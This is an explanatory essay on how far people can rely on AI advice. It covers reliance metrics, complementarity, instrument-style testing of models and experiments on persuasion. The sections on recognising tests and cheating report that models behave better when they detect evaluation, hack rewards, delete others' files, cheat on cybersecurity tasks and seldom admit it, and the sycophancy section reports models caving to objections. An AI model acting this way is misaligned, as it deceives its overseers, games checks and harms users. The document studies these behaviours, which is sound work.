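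In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which participants tried to identify fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. Participants did worse than they would have by always following the AI's verdicts, whatever kind of explanation came with those verdicts.

An experiment by Bansal and colleagues had a different result. It used questions from a law school admission test and made the AI about as accurate as the participants. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone. So the reply is strong when the AI is much more accurate than its user, which is when it has the best claim to be an authority, and weak when their accuracy is similar.

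Lange also argues that experts who always defer to an AI may lose the skill they need to notice its mistakes. A single experiment can't test this. If the doctor's accuracy fell from 75% to that of a coin toss, a doctor who always followed the AI would still be right 90% of the time. But the doctor's disagreement would no longer help identify which of the AI's answers to check.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

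Researchers often call reliance appropriate when people follow an AI's correct advice and reject its incorrect advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies and found three ways of applying this idea. Suppose a doctor and an AI both wrongly rule out an infection, and the doctor keeps that answer. Ten of the studies used an approach that counts this as overreliance, even though the doctor would have made the same mistake alone.

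Ten others followed Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, who exclude such cases. In their method, people answer first, then see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer. Only cases in which the first answer and the advice differ count toward two scores:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which people switch to the correct answer, out of those in which they were wrong at first and the AI was right.
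- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which people keep their correct answer, out of those in which they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

In the researchers' own experiment, also on fake hotel reviews, participants who saw the AI's verdicts without explanations scored about 30% and 72%. They rejected most of the advice that would have corrected them. But the researchers had selected reviews on which the AI was right only half the time, so always following it would have been slightly less accurate than the participants' own first answers.

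The two scores can be misleading if one ignores how often each kind of case occurs. If the AI's and the doctor's errors are independent, only the AI would be right for 225 of 1,000 patients, and only the doctor for 75. A doctor who scores 70% on both measures is right for 88.5% of all patients. A doctor who always follows the AI has much less balanced scores, 100% and 0%, but is right for 90%.

Schemmer and colleagues recognize that if nobody can detect the AI's errors, people should follow whichever is more accurate, their own judgment or the AI's. But they set this case aside and define reliance as appropriate only if the person with AI advice does better than either the person or the AI alone. By that definition, someone who always follows an AI that is never wrong doesn't rely on it appropriately, because they can't do better than the AI alone.

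Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They define a person's reliance level as how often the person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. The appropriate level is the one the ideal decision-maker would have.

Suppose 100 of the 300 patients about whom the doctor and the AI disagree are pregnant. The AI is right for 40 of the pregnant patients and the doctor for the other 60. Among the 200 who aren't pregnant, the AI is right for 185 and the doctor for 15. The ideal decision-maker follows the doctor for pregnant patients and the AI for everyone else, which is a reliance level of 67%. Including the patients about whom the doctor and the AI agree, this gives an accuracy of 92%, which Guo and colleagues call the *rational benchmark*. The *rational baseline* is the accuracy of always following the AI or always following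 the doctor, whichever is higher, and here it is 90%.

Two real doctors can lose accuracy in different ways. One always follows the AI and gets 90%, losing two percentage points by overrelying, which Guo and colleagues call *reliance loss*. The other follows the AI in the appropriate 67% of disagreements but chooses them at random. This doctor gets 85%, losing seven points by following the AI about the wrong patients, which they call *discrimination loss*. This is a good reason not to judge reliance by how often people accept advice.

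The distinction changes how to read Bansal and colleagues' experiment. They had suspected that explanations didn't help because they made people rely too much on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that participants did choose the AI's answers too often, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of their loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The size of that loss is uncertain because almost every question was unique, and the main estimate of the benchmark assumed that an ideal decision-maker would know who was right about each one. A more cautious estimate, which grouped similar questions, supported the same conclusions.

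### Complementarity

The ideal decision-maker in this example achieves complementarity, because the doctor and the AI together do better than either does alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán write the condition as:

*L*(team) < min{*L*(human), *L*(AI)}

Here *L* measures error on a set of cases with known answers. The ideal decision-maker is wrong about 8% of patients, compared with 10% for the AI and 25% for the doctor, so the condition holds. A team can also satisfy the condition by reaching an answer that neither member gave at first, a case that Schemmer and colleagues' scores leave out.

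Ferrario and colleagues make four criticisms of complementarity as a goal. There is no good theory of how it arises, and experiments often fail to produce it. Researchers can calculate it only once they know the correct answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whom to believe about today's patient. It requires only that the person and the AI do better together than either does alone. If the person is right 55% of the time and the AI 60%, they achieve it by reaching 62% together, which may still be far too low. Finally, it doesn't account for the size of the improvement or the resources needed to achieve it.

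To address the last problem, they subtract the cost from the gain:

net gain = reduction in error − *λ* × cost

*λ* is the smallest reduction in error that an institution will accept for each unit of resources used. Suppose reaching 92% accuracy instead of 90% takes the doctor an extra five minutes for each of the 300 disagreements, or 25 hours to avoid 20 errors. If the hospital requires at least one avoided error per hour (*λ* = 1), the net gain is negative (20 − 25 = −5). If it requires only half an error per hour (*λ* = 0.5), the net gain is positive (20 − 12.5 = 7.5).

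Ferrario and colleagues would keep complementarity as one of the reliability indicators in Durán's sense, though not a necessary one. On their view, a record of it gives patients some reason to accept what a doctor and an AI conclude together. They imagine Clarice, a forensic examiner who usually agrees with the tool that compares recorded voices. Working through a case with the tool makes the result slightly more accurate, but she has to document every additional step for the court, which delays investigations and hearings. Her laboratory welcomes the improvement when it adds little work or delay, and otherwise relies on using the tool only under the conditions for which it has been validated.

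## Testing AI models as instruments are tested

Laboratories expect the maker of a measuring instrument like Clarice's voice-comparison tool to state the range over which the instrument works and how large its errors are within that range. The instrument should give the same reading when someone measures the same thing twice, and it should still do so next year. The reading also shouldn't depend on who takes it.

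The woman's thermometer probably came with a leaflet that covers most of this, including its accuracy (for instance, within 0.1 °C between 35 °C and 42 °C). Nobody can write such a leaflet for a chatbot yet, but researchers have tested AI models on each of these points.

### Range

A thermometer's range can be stated as two temperatures, but to state a range for an AI model, researchers first need a scale of difficulty. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) proposes sorting tests of a skill from easy to hard and finding the hardest one on which a model makes no mistakes. The paper calls this the model's "reliability frontier". Six of its tests cover mathematics, from single operations to high school problems. A model might be reliable at multiplying single digits but not at solving word problems.

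This works if a model that can do hard tasks can also do easier ones, which isn't always true. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides visual perception into 21 abilities. GPT-6-Astra came first outright on 11 but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max on color perception. Accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5% and stayed low even as overall accuracy rose. So a user who knows only a model's overall score knows little about whether it can count.

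Models also tend to fail in the same ways. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 24 models' 8,573 failed first attempts at visual tasks by what went wrong. On tasks that five or more models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason. Asking a second model is therefore a poor way to find out whether a picture is outside the first model's range.

### Known error

Suppose a hospital asks a chatbot 300 kidney questions and it gets them all right. The hospital can't conclude that the chatbot never errs, but it can rule out a high error rate. If the chatbot has a probability *p* of being wrong on each question, independently of the others, it gets through *n* questions without an error with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. We can find the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

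(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small. For 300 questions, the limit is about 1%. A chatbot with a higher error rate would answer them all correctly less than 5% of the time, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit. A single mistake would raise the limit to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6%.

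It takes a lot of testing to establish a low error rate. To show that a chatbot errs less than once in 10,000 questions, the hospital would need 30,000 questions without a mistake. The tests in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* have between 100 and 274 questions each, so even a perfect score on one of them only shows that the error rate is below 1.1% to 3%, depending on the test's length. The questions also have to be a random sample of those the chatbot will face in use, and they have to be different from one another, since asking 30 questions ten times each isn't the same as asking 300.

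The hospital also needs to know the right answers, which can be hard to establish. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a widely used 2,500-question test of expert knowledge. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reported that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. If so, a model that answered all of those questions correctly would score only about 70% on them. *HLE-Verified* (2026), which checks and revises the exam, points out that people who compare models by overall score implicitly assume that such errors are few and evenly spread.

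### Stability over time

A thermometer stays the same device after someone buys it, apart from slow drift. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, calls chatbots "moving targets" because their developers may retrain or adjust them between one conversation and the next. When a chatbot stops giving an answer that people have ridiculed, it may have improved in general, or its developers may have fixed only that answer. Magnus concludes that chatbots have no meaningful single rate of true answers, since the rate also depends on the topic and on how the user words the question.

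Testers can measure an AI model's error rate for one version on one kind of question, but that rate may not hold after an update. Suppose a hospital's chatbot answered 3,000 questions without an error before an update and has answered 100 without an error since. The old record put the old version's error rate below 0.1%. On its own, the new record puts the new version's rate only below 3%. The old record is still some evidence about the new version if the two are similar, but it can't show how similar they are. New versions are usually better overall but can still be worse on particular topics, such as kidney disease.

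The hospital can solve most of this problem by saving its test questions and rerunning them after every update. It has to keep them private, because a developer could otherwise train the next version on them, deliberately or not.

### Stated confidence

Good instruments also come with a stated margin of error. A chatbot can state how confident it is in each answer, and researchers can test whether its confidence matches its accuracy. They group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The *expected calibration error* is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

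Suppose a chatbot gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and 45 of them are right, which is 75%. It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and 24 are right, which is 60%. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 percentage points. A stricter measure, the root-mean-square calibration error, squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. Here it is 11.6 points.

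*Humanity's Last Exam* uses the stricter measure. The leading models of early 2025 got fewer than 15% of its questions right, and their calibration errors were above 70 points because they usually gave wrong answers with high confidence.

This result looks worse than it is, because the exam's makers kept only questions that leading models had failed. A model that answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 80 right is perfectly calibrated on them, but on a test made up of the 20 it got wrong, its calibration error would be 80 points. So the exam shows that the models' confidence gave little sign of which questions they couldn't answer, but it doesn't show how far off their confidence was on ordinary questions.

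Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models hallucinate partly because of how researchers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores best if it always guesses. They propose deducting points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, guessing raises a model's expected score only when the guess has more than a 90% chance of being right. Better calibration would not determine how users interpret the confidence a model reports.

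### Repeated questions

A nurse who takes a temperature twice in a minute expects nearly the same reading. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether 18 models are similarly consistent. They used 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with a seed question and three close variants. In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) explains that a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, for a total of 16 right answers.

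The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. By the stricter standard, they completed an average of 85.8% of the families. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single try and completed 92.4% of the families. Claude Fable 5.2, which wasn't among the five, completed 73.7%, and the weakest model completed 18.6%.

Any source that makes mistakes will do worse when it has to be right 16 times, which explains much of this drop. If Astra's errors had been independent, it would have completed only about 70% of the families (0.978 to the 16th power). If its errors had all fallen within the same few families, it would have completed almost 98%. The actual figure is closer to 98%, so Astra's errors are concentrated. In the families it failed, it was wrong roughly three times in ten.

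A user can check a model's answer by asking the same question several times. If the model gets that question wrong three times in ten, the answers will often differ, and the user can take that as a warning. Repetition won't expose an error that the model makes every time, just as a second reading won't reveal that a thermometer reads half a degree high.

The exam doesn't give an error rate for everyday use either, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four attempts. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the seed questions, according to Faisal. The matching figure for the models is 96% to 98%, not 85.8%.

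About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving images, including 23% from miscounting. The best models' scores imply that they still counted correctly most of the time, but no model in *HumanSightBench* got more than 27.5% of its counting questions right. Listing "counts objects in pictures" on a model's leaflet would therefore be useless, because whether the model can count them depends on the pictures.

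### Agreeing with the user

Two nurses who read the same thermometer see the same number, even if one expects a fever. A chatbot's answers are less independent of the user because of *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested three leading chatbots by asking them mathematical and medical questions and then objecting to their answers. The chatbots changed their answers to agree with the objection in about 58% of cases. The change corrected a wrong answer in 44% of all cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 15%.

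The 44% is less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers knew the right answers and supplied them in their objections, which a user who doesn't know the answer can't do. The models are also old now. The AI security company Gray Swan publishes test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists a sycophancy score of 17.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released in November 2026. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't show how much sycophancy has declined.

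Sycophancy makes a chatbot's agreement weaker evidence. Suppose that when patients describe their symptoms neutrally, a chatbot is right about 90% of those who have a kidney infection and 90% of those who don't. A diagnosis of infection from it has a likelihood ratio of 9. Now suppose that when users mention their own guess, it automatically agrees with them 20% of the time and judges the case as before the other 80%. If the woman writes that she thinks she has a kidney infection, the chatbot will agree with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 92% if she has one, and with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28% if she doesn't. Its agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 3.3.

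If it disagrees with her, however, its answer is as strong as evidence as it would be without the sycophancy. It disagrees with probability 72% if she has no infection and 8% if she has one, which is again a ratio of 9. So users should discount agreement from a sycophantic adviser but not disagreement. Better still, they can ask about the symptoms without saying what they hope or suspect.

### Recognizing a test

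A thermometer gives the same reading in a testing laboratory as in a bedroom, but an AI model can tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, on the same scale used for the network that sorted faces, where guessing scores 0.5.

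Some evidence suggests that AI models can recognize safety tests and behave differently as a result. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, have described models writing during a safety test that they were probably being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that when researchers suppressed patterns inside the model associated with recognizing tests, it misbehaved more often in some cases. Some of the model's good behavior in tests may therefore have depended on recognizing them as tests.

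Suppressing patterns inside a network can have side effects, so this experiment doesn't measure how much the model's behavior differs in real use. But it is a reason not to treat good behavior in an obvious test as representative.

### Cheating on the task

Models also cheat. Developers call it *reward hacking* when a model satisfies whatever checks its work without doing the work properly. Gray Swan measures how often this happens when AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer, work on ordinary assignments. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

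The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the results in early December 2026 ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, in 4.1% (interval 1.2% to 7.8%), which shows how quickly a record can go out of date.

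Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to developers. The main limitation is that there are only 25 scenarios. Even if they were a random sample of the tasks people give to agents, and a model behaved well in all of them, it might still cheat on up to 12% of tasks by the 3/*n* rule.

Cheating also makes other test results less trustworthy. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on a set of cybersecurity exercises. Their average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% without cheating (for example, looking up a published solution). The score measured how often the models produced the right answer, which they could do without solving the problem. Explicitly telling the models not to cheat, and warning them of the consequences, lowered the average cheating rate from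 33.0% to 8.5% but raised the rate in four models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on similar exercises and found cheating attempts in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. It used another AI model to look for cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds because that model may have missed some cases. The tested models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time when researchers asked them afterwards, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

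### Whether a test record carries over to use

One response is that these are error rates like any others. Ordinary instruments also behave differently under different conditions, which is why their leaflets state an operating temperature. If a model cheats on some kinds of task, researchers can measure how often and publish the rate for each kind. Gray Swan's results support this view, since they show very clear differences between models that anyone choosing an agent would want to know about. The response also doesn't require a theory of what the model intends, and AISI notes that cheating doesn't imply a humanlike intention to deceive.

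The opposing view is that a model's test record can't predict its behavior in use, because that behavior depends on the conditions that differ between testing and use. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how much a rate can depend on context. In experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models, 33% cheated in the first round, when they had no earlier work by teammates to look at, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbor and 2% for the others. A company that tested an agent alone and then put it in a team could be very wrong about how often it would cheat.

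Vaid's results don't defeat the first view, because Vaid found the dependence by experiment and a company can now test its agents in teams. A model that recognizes tests is a harder case. Suppose it never cheats when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 90% of them. A developer runs 3,000 trials and sees no cheating. Only about 300 of those trials are evidence about what the model does when it doesn't recognize a test, so they put its cheating rate in use below 1%, not below 0.1%. In general, if the model recognizes a share *r* of the tests, the limit is:

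3 / ((1 − *r*) × *n*)

As *r* approaches 1, the limit becomes useless however many trials the developer runs. Developers can only estimate *r*, because a model may recognize a test without writing that it does.

Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently when they were being tested. Their software detected the official emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a model could pick up such a tendency in training without anyone intending it. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road, and a developer can likewise check a random sample of what a model does in real use.

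How much this matters depends on what the test is for. Recognizing an exam probably doesn't make a chatbot more accurate about kidneys, so a good sample of patients' questions should give a fair estimate of its accuracy on such questions. Test records are much weaker evidence about whether an agent will follow the rules when nobody seems to be checking. The second view is closer to the truth there, at least until developers can measure how often their models recognize tests.

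### Correcting an AI's labels

In some uses, people can check a random sample of the AI's actual work, and then the instrument model works well. Suppose a health service has 10,000 texts from patients and wants to know what share of them report a fever. An AI model reads all of them and flags 30%. People then read 500 of the texts, chosen at random. In this sample the AI flagged 32%, but the people flag only 26%. The AI's figure is therefore about six percentage points too high, and the health service can correct for that:

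30% + (26% − 32%) = 24%

The AI flagged a larger share of the texts in the sample than in the whole collection, so the sample seems to have a slightly higher share of fever reports. The 26% that people found in the sample is therefore probably a little too high for the whole collection.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced this method under the name prediction-powered inference in 2023. It can give a more precise estimate than the hand-checked sample alone. Suppose the AI wrongly flagged 8% of the 500 hand-checked texts and missed a fever in 2%. The corrected estimate then has a margin of error of about 2.9 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for the sample alone. People would have to read about 900 texts to get the smaller margin without the AI. With a worse AI, the margin grows and can even exceed that of the sample alone, but the AI's mistakes still don't bias the estimate.

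The method requires a random sample, so people can't just check the texts that look difficult. The same version of the AI, with the same instructions, has to label all the texts, and its training data can't include the 500 human labels. The human labels have to be right, or at least be the standard the health service cares about. Žliobaitė's point that a learned instrument's training determines what it measures is less of a problem here, because the people who read the sample decide what counts as reporting a fever.

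Recognizing a test wouldn't help the AI either. If the health service draws the sample after the AI has labeled all the texts, the AI can't tell from them which ones people will check.

The correction applies only to the total. The health service still doesn't know which of the 3,000 texts were flagged by mistake, so a nurse deciding whether to call a patient back needs to read that patient's text.

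## Experiments on whether people learn an AI's track record

People who treat an AI system as an instrument should rely on it as much as its record warrants, so it matters whether they can learn that record. Two older papers tested when people rely on algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people forecast how well business students had done and then choose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. The model was more accurate, but participants who had seen how its forecasts turned out were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform them. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph and then showed them all the same second estimate. On average, people moved 45% of the way toward it if they thought it came from an algorithm,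 and 30% if they thought it came from other people. This is compatible with the earlier result because, as Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the earlier experiments usually chose the model if they hadn't yet seen it make mistakes.

### Five conversations with an adviser

Unlike those algorithms, a chatbot can argue for its answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn an AI adviser's record when they can talk to it. They ran four experiments and published their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, half of them about physics. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each,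 and could change their answer after each conversation.

The adviser was an AI model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers measured how often it persuaded the participant.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation, and the fifth question was one they had been very unsure about. The adviser that had always been right persuaded 95% of them, the one that had been right half the time persuaded 80%, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. So the students learned from the record, but less than they could have. With only two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because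 people can choose the other answer. Students who had watched the adviser fail four times therefore had good reason to keep the answer it was arguing against. Most of them followed it anyway, though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 afterward.

In the second experiment, 128 other students never learned the right answers. The three advisers persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of them, so their track records made no difference.

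The third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and made persuasion harder. The fifth question was now one that the participant had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. About half the participants had conversations as before, while the others saw only a hint from an AI assistant, which stated an answer without giving reasons. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer.

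| Adviser's record | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Wrong four times | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

With feedback, people relied much more on the adviser with the good record. Without feedback, they relied slightly more on the adviser that had always been wrong, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

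The people who had seen the good record confirmed were also the ones most often misled on the last question. Siding with the adviser was still a reasonable bet, because it had been right about all of the first four questions, while the participants had answered those questions confidently and got only two right. The bet failed because the researchers had arranged for the adviser to be wrong on the last question, which illustrates Durán's point that a perfect record doesn't guarantee reliability.

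### Learning without feedback

Jones and colleagues had expected participants to pick up indirect clues to an adviser's reliability even without seeing its record, as people had in some earlier experiments with human advisers. For example, an adviser that contradicts things you are sure of is probably unreliable.

The design made this clue useless. Participants were confident about all of the first four questions but had got two of them wrong. Every adviser agreed with them twice and disagreed twice, so one that was always right contradicted them as often as one that was always wrong. Outside the laboratory, people are presumably right more often when they feel sure, so a very bad adviser would be easier to notice.

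Participants resisted some of the false arguments. In the third experiment, people without feedback accepted 81% of the adviser's true claims and 48% of its false ones on the first four questions, counting only cases in which it disagreed with them. People who saw only hints accepted 25% of the true claims and 32% of the false ones. So conversation made people easier to persuade, but on these questions it increased acceptance of true claims much more than of false ones. Resisting the false claims didn't make people without feedback more wary of the adviser on the last question.

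Across the four experiments, this advantage for the truth depended on how sure people had been of their first answer. Jones and colleagues estimate it at about 17 percentage points for people who were 90% sure and about one point for people who were 50% sure. The woman with the fever asked the chatbot because she didn't know the answer, so she is in a poor position to notice a bad argument about her kidneys. Participants who rated themselves as more expert on a subject were no harder to persuade.

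Without feedback, people have to rely on what they already expect. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) gave people identical advice labeled as coming from an AI or from humans, and didn't tell them which answers were right. People used the AI's advice more often when dating paintings, recognizing cities and guessing incomes. They used the human advice more often when detecting sarcasm, which most of them thought people do better.

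These expectations can be strong. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) asked 300 people to rate health claims, then showed them an AI system's verdicts, which were wrong half the time. Even when the system gave no explanation, more than half of the participants moved toward its verdict. High initial trust can be reasonable, since today's chatbots usually answer such questions correctly, but people may have no way to find out when it is misplaced.

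### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, 263 American adults got advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. Both kinds of adviser had to argue for an assigned answer, and everyone received feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. On the last question, they ended up with the AI's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right, but 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

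The difference doesn't seem to come mainly from people trusting an adviser more when they believe it is a machine. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of adviser they had. Afterward, 94% of those with the AI correctly judged that it was one, but about half of those with a human adviser also thought they had an AI. Participants who made that mistake were about as easy to persuade as those who correctly judged that their adviser was human.

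What the advisers wrote probably mattered more. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' messages, and the humans often argued badly. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. They were also ordinary participants with no special knowledge of the questions, so the result doesn't show that people would believe a chatbot over a doctor.

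Advice may also influence people less when money is at stake. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to charity. Some first talked to ChatGPT-5.5 and others to another person, and the researchers told them truthfully which it was. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much people gave. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they had less reason to be careful. But how much to give depends on a person's values, and people may defer to advice less on values than on physics.

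### Mistakes and deception

A doctor, unlike a thermometer, can lie as well as be wrong. Jones and colleagues asked participants how likely it was that the adviser's false statements were mistakes, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to mislead them. In the first experiment, the adviser that was always wrong received average ratings of 5.7 out of 7 for mistakes and 5.9 for instructions to mislead. Participants noticed a problem but couldn't tell which explanation was correct. The model could have answered the questions correctly but was following instructions to argue for the wrong answers.

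The explanation for an adviser's track record may not matter to someone deciding whether to follow it on another question of the same kind. It matters more when the questions change. Suppose a shopping assistant recommends a bad vacuum cleaner. If it lacks information about vacuum cleaners, its advice about kettles may still be good. If the shop has told it to promote the most profitable products, its advice about kettles is suspect too, even if it has good information about them. The customer could reasonably feel betrayed only in the second case, and only by the shop.

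### From five questions to everyday use

The experiments by Jones and colleagues differ from everyday use of AI in several ways. The participants in the first three were undergraduates at one American university, and the questions were so hard that their first answers were no better than guesses. Those experiments used GPT-4.5, an older model that is no longer available. The researchers told it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. Each participant had only five short conversations, all in one session.

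Real chatbots are rarely wrong every time, which makes their records harder to learn. Suppose the woman with the fever wants to know whether a chatbot is right about 95% of kidney questions or only 80%. A 95% accurate chatbot would get four out of four right about 81% of the time, and an 80% accurate one about 41% of the time. Four right answers are therefore only weak evidence that she has the better one. If she initially thought the two equally likely, she would need 18 right answers in a row to be 95% sure she had the better one.

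Few patients ask 18 questions about their kidneys and find out the correct answer to each, so even someone who learned perfectly from feedback would usually need a record that someone else compiled.

### What people think a model knows

People who don't know a model's record might still be able to judge its individual answers. Mark Steyvers, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, and his colleagues tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Participants read answers from language models, with explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' confidence, which they calculated from the models' internal probabilities.

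The models' own confidence matched their accuracy much better than the participants' estimates did. This was mainly because participants were very confident in answers that were often wrong, at least on multiple-choice questions. The models were overconfident on those questions too, but less so. Steyvers calls this difference between people and models the "calibration gap" (quoted in UC Irvine, 2025). The participants were also worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones (the "discrimination gap").

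Longer explanations made participants more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the explanations to express a level of doubt that matched the model's own confidence.

Models have become much more accurate since then, which may have reduced people's overestimation of their accuracy more than it has helped people spot wrong answers. Suppose people assume that a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and its accuracy rises from 70% to 90%. Their assumption is now correct, even though they have learned nothing, but they may still be unable to tell which 10% of its answers are wrong.

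### Tools and partners

The most direct way to compare the two ways of treating AI advice is to present the same system to some people as a tool and to others as something like a person. Few experiments have done this, and their results are mixed.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, showed three groups of people different short videos, which presented language models as machines, tools or companions. A fourth group saw no video. In the second of their two studies, 604 people then answered eight hard factual questions with help from an AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half came with explanations that contradicted them.

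The videos changed what people believed about language models more than how they used them. People who saw the companion video attributed more mental abilities, such as having intentions, to the models. But participants agreed with Theta's answers about equally often after the companion video (77%), the machine video (75%), the tool video (74%) and no video (76%).

The machine video did make people more sensitive to contradictions. On average, participants agreed with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the inconsistent ones, but those who had seen the machine video agreed with only 57% of the inconsistent ones. This is some evidence that thinking of AI as a machine makes people more careful. The extra care wouldn't have made them more accurate in this study, because Theta's inconsistent answers were right as often as its consistent ones. In everyday use, a contradiction is probably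 a better sign of error than it was here.

In the first study, people who saw the tool video reported more trust in the models' answers than people who saw the companion video (4.8 against 4.3 out of 7), so presenting AI as a tool doesn't simply make people more skeptical.

*What's the Difference?* (2026) is closer to the situation of the woman with the fever. It tested whether people diagnosing themselves with an AI's help respond differently to a humanlike voice and a machinelike one. Participants noticed the difference, but it had no detectable effect on how often they changed their diagnosis. The AI's advice shifted their confidence by about one point, and this shift differed by only 0.05 points between the voices (95% interval −0.33 to 0.24).

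Other ways of making AI seem more human have also had small or inconsistent effects:

- *Design.* In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), an experiment with 2,400 people in several countries, people rated a chatbot with a more humanlike design as more humanlike, but not as more intelligent or competent. The effects on trust varied around the world.
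- *Descriptions.* *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) found that describing AI in humanlike terms made little difference to what people thought of it. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), people favored the humanlike description 57% of the time when it portrayed a system as thinking. When it portrayed the system as an agent, they favored it 47% of the time, which isn't clearly different from an even split.
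- *Values.* *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found, as its title states, that people relied less on an AI presented as having values.
- *The first person.* There is less evidence about whether it matters that chatbots call themselves "I". *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), which studies how to make AI-written text seem less human, asked people what they could identify as humanlike. It points out that many aspects of language can affect people without their awareness, so their answers may not reveal everything that influences them.

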